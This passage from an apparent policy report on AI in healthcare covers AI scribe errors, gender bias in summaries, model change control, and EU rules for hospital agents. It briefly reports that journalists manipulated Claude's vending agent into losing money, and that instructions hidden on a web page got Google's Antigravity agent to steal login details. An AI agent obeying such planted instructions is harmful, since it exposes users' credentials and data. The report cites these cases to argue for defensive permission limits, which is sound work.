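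That registration offered limited protection because developers of Class I devices generally declare their own compliance. HTN reports that the National Commission thought self-declaration left regulators with a limited understanding of the risks. The bigger loss comes after launch, because the maker of an ordinary scribe, unlike the maker of a device, has no legal duty to monitor it in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA.

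The scribe company and the hospital still have to show that the product is safe. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* explains that England's paired safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, apply to digital products in the NHS, including those that are not medical devices. Neither standard is aimed at the company that makes the language model. The guidance also says hospitals should collect monitoring data independently of the supplier. But suppliers certify themselves for the NHS list, and NHS England carries out only "preliminary completion checks" on their evidence.

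### How often do scribes make mistakes?

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the same 142 simulated or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes in June and August 2026. An AI model searched every note for errors, and then that model and one from another company tried to refute each suspected error. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes.

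One note recorded a definite aspirin allergy in a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer was inaudible. Another halved a paracetamol dose. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. The scribes had no patient records, so they probably invented more names and dates than they would in a hospital. Excluding invented names and dates, the rate was 24.8%.

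The result depends heavily on how strictly someone counts. When Fox and colleagues gave the same AI reviewer a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of candidate errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of a sample of notes contained an error. Two clinicians upheld 32 of 33 errors that had passed the strict review, but they also upheld all 13 rejected candidates they saw. Either the strict count misses many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever a checker flags. (Fox's company, Composo, sells tools for evaluating AI, so it benefits from interest in the problem, but the researchers have published their findings and methods for others to check.)

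*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which doctors reviewed 356 drafts of their own notes written by an AI scribe. They found omissions in 18%, invented content in 11.5%, and an error that could cause serious harm in 5.3%. The doctors were volunteers and chose which notes to assess, so the true rates could be higher or lower. Among 960 notes with editing data, doctors left 14.9% unchanged. Some of those drafts were no doubt correct, but we can't tell from this figure how many a doctor had read.

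*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Asgari and colleagues that found a much lower figure, with invented content in 1.47% of sentences. But if errors occurred independently, about 26% of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one, since 1 − (1 − 0.0147)^20 is about 0.26. A supplier could therefore advertise the per-sentence rate while a critic cites the per-note rate from the same evidence.

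HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026) describes a comparison of 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers on five standard cases. The AI notes scored lower and did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). But people make mistakes in notes too, and the human note-takers may have been more careful than a doctor at the end of a clinic, so a hospital should also measure the notes its own doctors write without a scribe.

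Buyers don't always give accuracy much weight. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province approved 20 AI scribe suppliers. All 20 had produced inaccurate notes from two simulated consultations, and 12 had recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. Accuracy counted for 4% of a bidder's score and a presence in Ontario for 30%. Accuracy had no minimum mark, so a supplier could score zero on it and still be approved.

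Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the Ontario tests covered 2024-era products and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian policy institute, also considers the inaccuracies manageable if buyers are disciplined and people review the output. Falk is right that the results are out of date, but the 2026 products that Fox and colleagues tested still made serious mistakes. Buyers therefore have to set a minimum accuracy and repeat the test when the product changes.

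### Summaries of social care records

Councils also use language models to condense long case files, and a summary can be accurate and still mislead a social worker. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested this with descriptions of 617 older people's needs from a London council's records. He used Meta's Llama 3 model to make a copy of each description with only the person's gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". He left out texts in which the swap would alter the meaning, such as those mentioning a mastectomy.

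Four models then summarised both versions at six length limits, which produced 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma dated from 2024, and BART and T5 from 2019. Rickman compared the tone of the summaries, how often they mentioned health problems, and the individual words they used.

He found no significant gender differences with Llama 3. Gemma used about 5% more physical-health terms for men than for women with identical records. It used "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them for men, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications". A search for invented diagnoses found just 18 across all the summaries, so the gap arose mainly because Gemma left out information about women.

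A social worker who checked the woman's summary against her file would find nothing false. The difference shows up only when someone compares the two versions, so reviewing summaries one at a time is a poor safeguard. But Rickman didn't test whether the wording changes how much care anyone gets. The records came from one council and were at most 500 words each. Llama 3 had also tidied the texts before any model summarised them, which may have made them easier for Llama 3 itself to summarise.

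Newer models have since replaced both Llama 3 and that version of Gemma, so a council can't use the result to choose a product today. The method is still useful, and Rickman has published the code. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* concludes from his study that choosing a model is a clinical decision. If so, replacing one must be too. If a supplier had moved from Llama 3 to Gemma, a council's summaries could have started to play down women's needs with nothing else on the screen changing.

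The University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has led work on generative AI in social care with care providers, care workers, technology companies and people who draw on care. The group's 2024 statement defines responsible use as use that supports, and does not undermine, values such as human rights, independence, choice, dignity and equality. Guidance for these groups followed in 2025. This work gives people who receive care a say in what the technology is for, which Rickman's word counts cannot do, but it sets no scores that a system must reach.

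A council could turn "equality" into a requirement by running 300 gender-swapped records through the product before launch and after every model change. Reviewers would count the care needs missing from each summary without knowing which version they were reading. If the women's summaries left out more needs than the men's, by more than chance would explain, social workers would go back to reading the full records.

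### Change control

The FDA can approve some updates to a medical device before they are made. In a predetermined change control plan, the developer describes the changes it expects to make, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Congress wrote this into law in December 2022, and the agency completed its guidance for AI devices two years later.

A plan has three parts. For the invented sepsis alert, the description of modifications might specify that the developer will retrain the model once a year on newer patient records. The modification protocol would specify the training data, the tests, the results needed to pass and how the developer will release the update. The impact assessment would weigh the benefits against risks such as a drop in accuracy for patients with kidney failure. If the new version passes, the developer can release it without another application. The developer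 can't do this for a version that fails or for changes outside the plan.

The method requires a developer to set the pass mark before it has a new product to sell. But an update that passes the developer's tests can still do badly at a particular hospital, as the different thresholds for Epic's second sepsis model suggest. A plan also works best for changes the developer controls. A scribe company can't describe next year's language model if another company is still building it. And a scribe that only drafts notes will usually have no device plan.

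Britain has yet to adopt an equivalent. HTN reports that the National Commission found it increasingly impractical to identify and check every change before a product goes on sale, and asked the MHRA for a way to authorise changes in advance. For now, hospitals have to rely on their contracts. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the MHRA, tells hospital boards to secure rights to check performance and manage changes, including "at AI model update milestones".

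A hospital first has to know that an update has happened. Fox and colleagues had no version numbers for the three scribes they tested, so they could identify the products only by date. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* adds that hospitals can judge a scribe only by its output, because the models inside are proprietary. The invented hospital's contract might therefore include these terms.

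| Term | What the scribe company agrees to |
|---|---|
| Version label | Every note carries a label that changes whenever the company changes the model, its instructions or the templates. |
| Notice | The company gives 30 days' notice of a change, or one working day for an urgent security repair. |
| Test access | The hospital can run the old and new versions side by side before doctors use the new one. |
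| Right to refuse | If the new version fails the hospital's test, the company keeps the hospital on the old one. |
| Rollback | For 90 days after a change, the company restores the old version within four hours of a request. |
| No old version | If the company can't restore it, the hospital may stop using the scribe and stop paying. |

The last term matters because the scribe company may not control the old version either. Model developers retire old models, so a scribe company should promise a rollback only for as long as its supplier promises to keep the old model available. Doctors also need to be able to write notes without the scribe.

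For the test, the hospital keeps a fixed set of 300 recorded consultations played by actors. The recordings should be full of things scribes are known to get wrong, such as "fifteen" and "fifty", inaudible answers about allergies, telephone calls with no examination, and a range of accents. Ordinary conversations would probably miss rare errors. If the scribe gets a dose wrong in one note in 2,000, there is only a 14% chance of seeing such an error in 300 notes. Some recordings should also involve an interpreter. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, two scribes carried 11 and 12 of 20 interpreting mistakes into their notes.

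Suppose the old version makes a serious error on six recordings and the new one on 15, with four recordings in both groups. The update has fixed two errors and introduced 11. If the two versions were equally reliable, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time, so the hospital has good grounds to refuse the update. Using the same recordings for both versions makes a small test more informative, because differences between patients can't explain the result.

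The marking must also stay fixed. A change of instruction changed Fox and colleagues' count far more than most updates would. A hospital that uses AI to mark the notes should therefore re-mark the old ones whenever it changes the marking model. It should also replace some recordings each year, because the scribe company's servers will have processed them and the company could tune its product to pass. NHS England plans a centre of excellence for these products, which could keep one test set for everyone, including small practices, and publish the results for each version.

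### Agents and the gaps in the EU chain

An agent is an AI system that can take a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a booking system, with limited human supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. After early losses, an improved version did much better in the company's own offices. But at the *Wall Street Journal*, where staff found new ways to manipulate it, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. For a hospital, an agent's success at one site is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed at another.

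Gardhouse and colleagues examine how the EU AI Act would treat a high-risk agent built on one of the most advanced models. The model developer must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale ones such as cyberattacks or loss of control. The product developer has the Act's usual provider duties for the agent. The deployer has the lightest duties, although it decides which tools and permissions the agent gets. The table applies their analysis to a hospital.

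| What could go wrong | Who has the means to prevent it | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can cancel appointments when it only needs to book them. | The hospital, which sets its permissions. | The product developer must design for safe use. The hospital has no specific duty to limit permissions. |
| A new model version starts to misread requests. | The model developer, which knows what it changed. | The product developer must manage the risk, but may get only general information about the model. |
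| The booking tool returns another patient's details. | The company that makes the tool. | The product developer, largely through its contract. The toolmaker is outside the Act's main roles. |
| Two companies' agents keep cancelling each other's bookings. | Nobody alone, since each company sees only its own agent. | Each product developer, for its own agent. |

Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act doesn't require deployers to implement a developer's oversight measures. They may be understating the duty, because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use. A hospital that ignored an instruction to have a doctor approve every order would probably be in breach. But the hospital's duty then depends on what the instructions require, and a developer that wants to sell a labour-saving product has a reason to ask for few approvals.

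The Act's stop button is less useful for an agent than for a sepsis alert. An automatic shutdown works only for events that someone predicted. Reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there is none once a patient has read a message telling her to stop taking her tablets.

### Requirements for a hospital agent

Suppose the invented hospital wants an agent to book appointments, prepare blood-test orders and message patients. The hospital could start with a short list of actions the agent is allowed to take.

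| Task | What the agent may do alone | What needs approval first |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Book a free slot, or move a routine visit by up to seven days at the patient's request. | A clerk approves every cancellation and longer delay. |
| Blood tests | Fill in an order form with tests the doctor named aloud. | The doctor approves the order before it reaches the laboratory. |
| Messages | Send reminders in fixed wording. | A nurse approves anything about symptoms, results or treatment. |
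| Anything else | Nothing. | The hospital must add the task to this list and test it first. |

The hospital has to enforce the list through the permissions on the agent's account, because a written instruction to the model is too weak. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a case in which attackers hid instructions on a web page and got Google's Antigravity agent to steal login details. Someone could hide similar text in a referral letter. An agent whose account can't prescribe or export records can do much less damage if it follows the hidden instructions.

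Approval points can also change the agent's legal status. In the MHRA's examples, filling in a form for a doctor to confirm is administrative work, but choosing and ordering tests without review makes the product a medical device. Too many approvals would again lead staff to click "yes" without reading. The hospital should require approval only for actions that could cause serious harm, and measure how many planted errors the approvers catch.

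For each action, the log records the time, the model version, what the agent read, which tool it used, what happened and who approved it. The hospital keeps these logs for two years, well beyond the EU's six-month minimum, because a cancelled follow-up may not cause harm until the next year. The stop procedure might read:

> Any staff member may stop the agent without asking permission. The duty manager then suspends its account in the booking, laboratory and messaging systems within five minutes. Within an hour, a clerk lists every unfinished task and every action since the last correct one, and a nurse phones any patient who may be at risk. The agent may send no more than 60 messages an hour, and each message is held for 15 minutes before it is sent. Staff rehearse the procedure every three months.

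The limit and the delay matter because people are slow to notice faults. If staff take 45 minutes to spot one and stop the queue, about 30 wrong messages will have gone out. An agent with no limit could have sent thousands. The delay makes every reminder a little late, and a busy clinic may reach the hourly limit, but the hospital can raise the limit once it has evidence from smaller numbers of messages.

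### Is it enough to limit permitted uses?

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that rules based on intended use can keep up with agents, because the risks depend on tools and settings that had not been decided when the product went on sale. Requirements written separately for each use will always be behind, since a model can take on a new task as soon as a user types a request.

A hospital doesn't have to allow every use of a model. It can turn off optional features, refuse permissions and approve one task at a time. Limiting uses also reduces testing time. If clinicians take five minutes to mark each of 300 notes, testing one use after an update takes 25 hours. With four updates a year, testing ten uses would take 1,000 hours, while testing two would take 200. The European Commission's draft guidelines also encourage developers to limit uses, because they treat a general-purpose system as high-risk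 unless its developer clearly rules out high-risk uses in all its materials.

But restrictions work only if staff follow them. Ontario's government had approved one generative AI website for its staff, Microsoft's Copilot Chat, but the Auditor General of Ontario found that other popular sites accounted for 94% of their use. The auditor also describes a privacy breach at an Ontario hospital, where an unapproved transcription tool recorded a meeting about patients and sent the notes to current and former staff. A hospital that bans a convenient tool needs to offer a good alternative, or some staff will turn to tools whose use it doesn't log.

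Limiting a model to a narrow use also doesn't make it accurate or stop it from changing. Writing up a consultation is about as limited as a language model's work gets in a hospital, and AI scribes still invent allergies. Limiting uses is the best place to start because the hospital can do it without anyone's permission and it removes much of the risk that agents pose, but it can't replace testing each new version. If a supplier won't provide version labels, notice of changes or a way back to the old model, the hospital should not use that supplier's product for doses, test orders or decisions about care, even if the current version passes every test.
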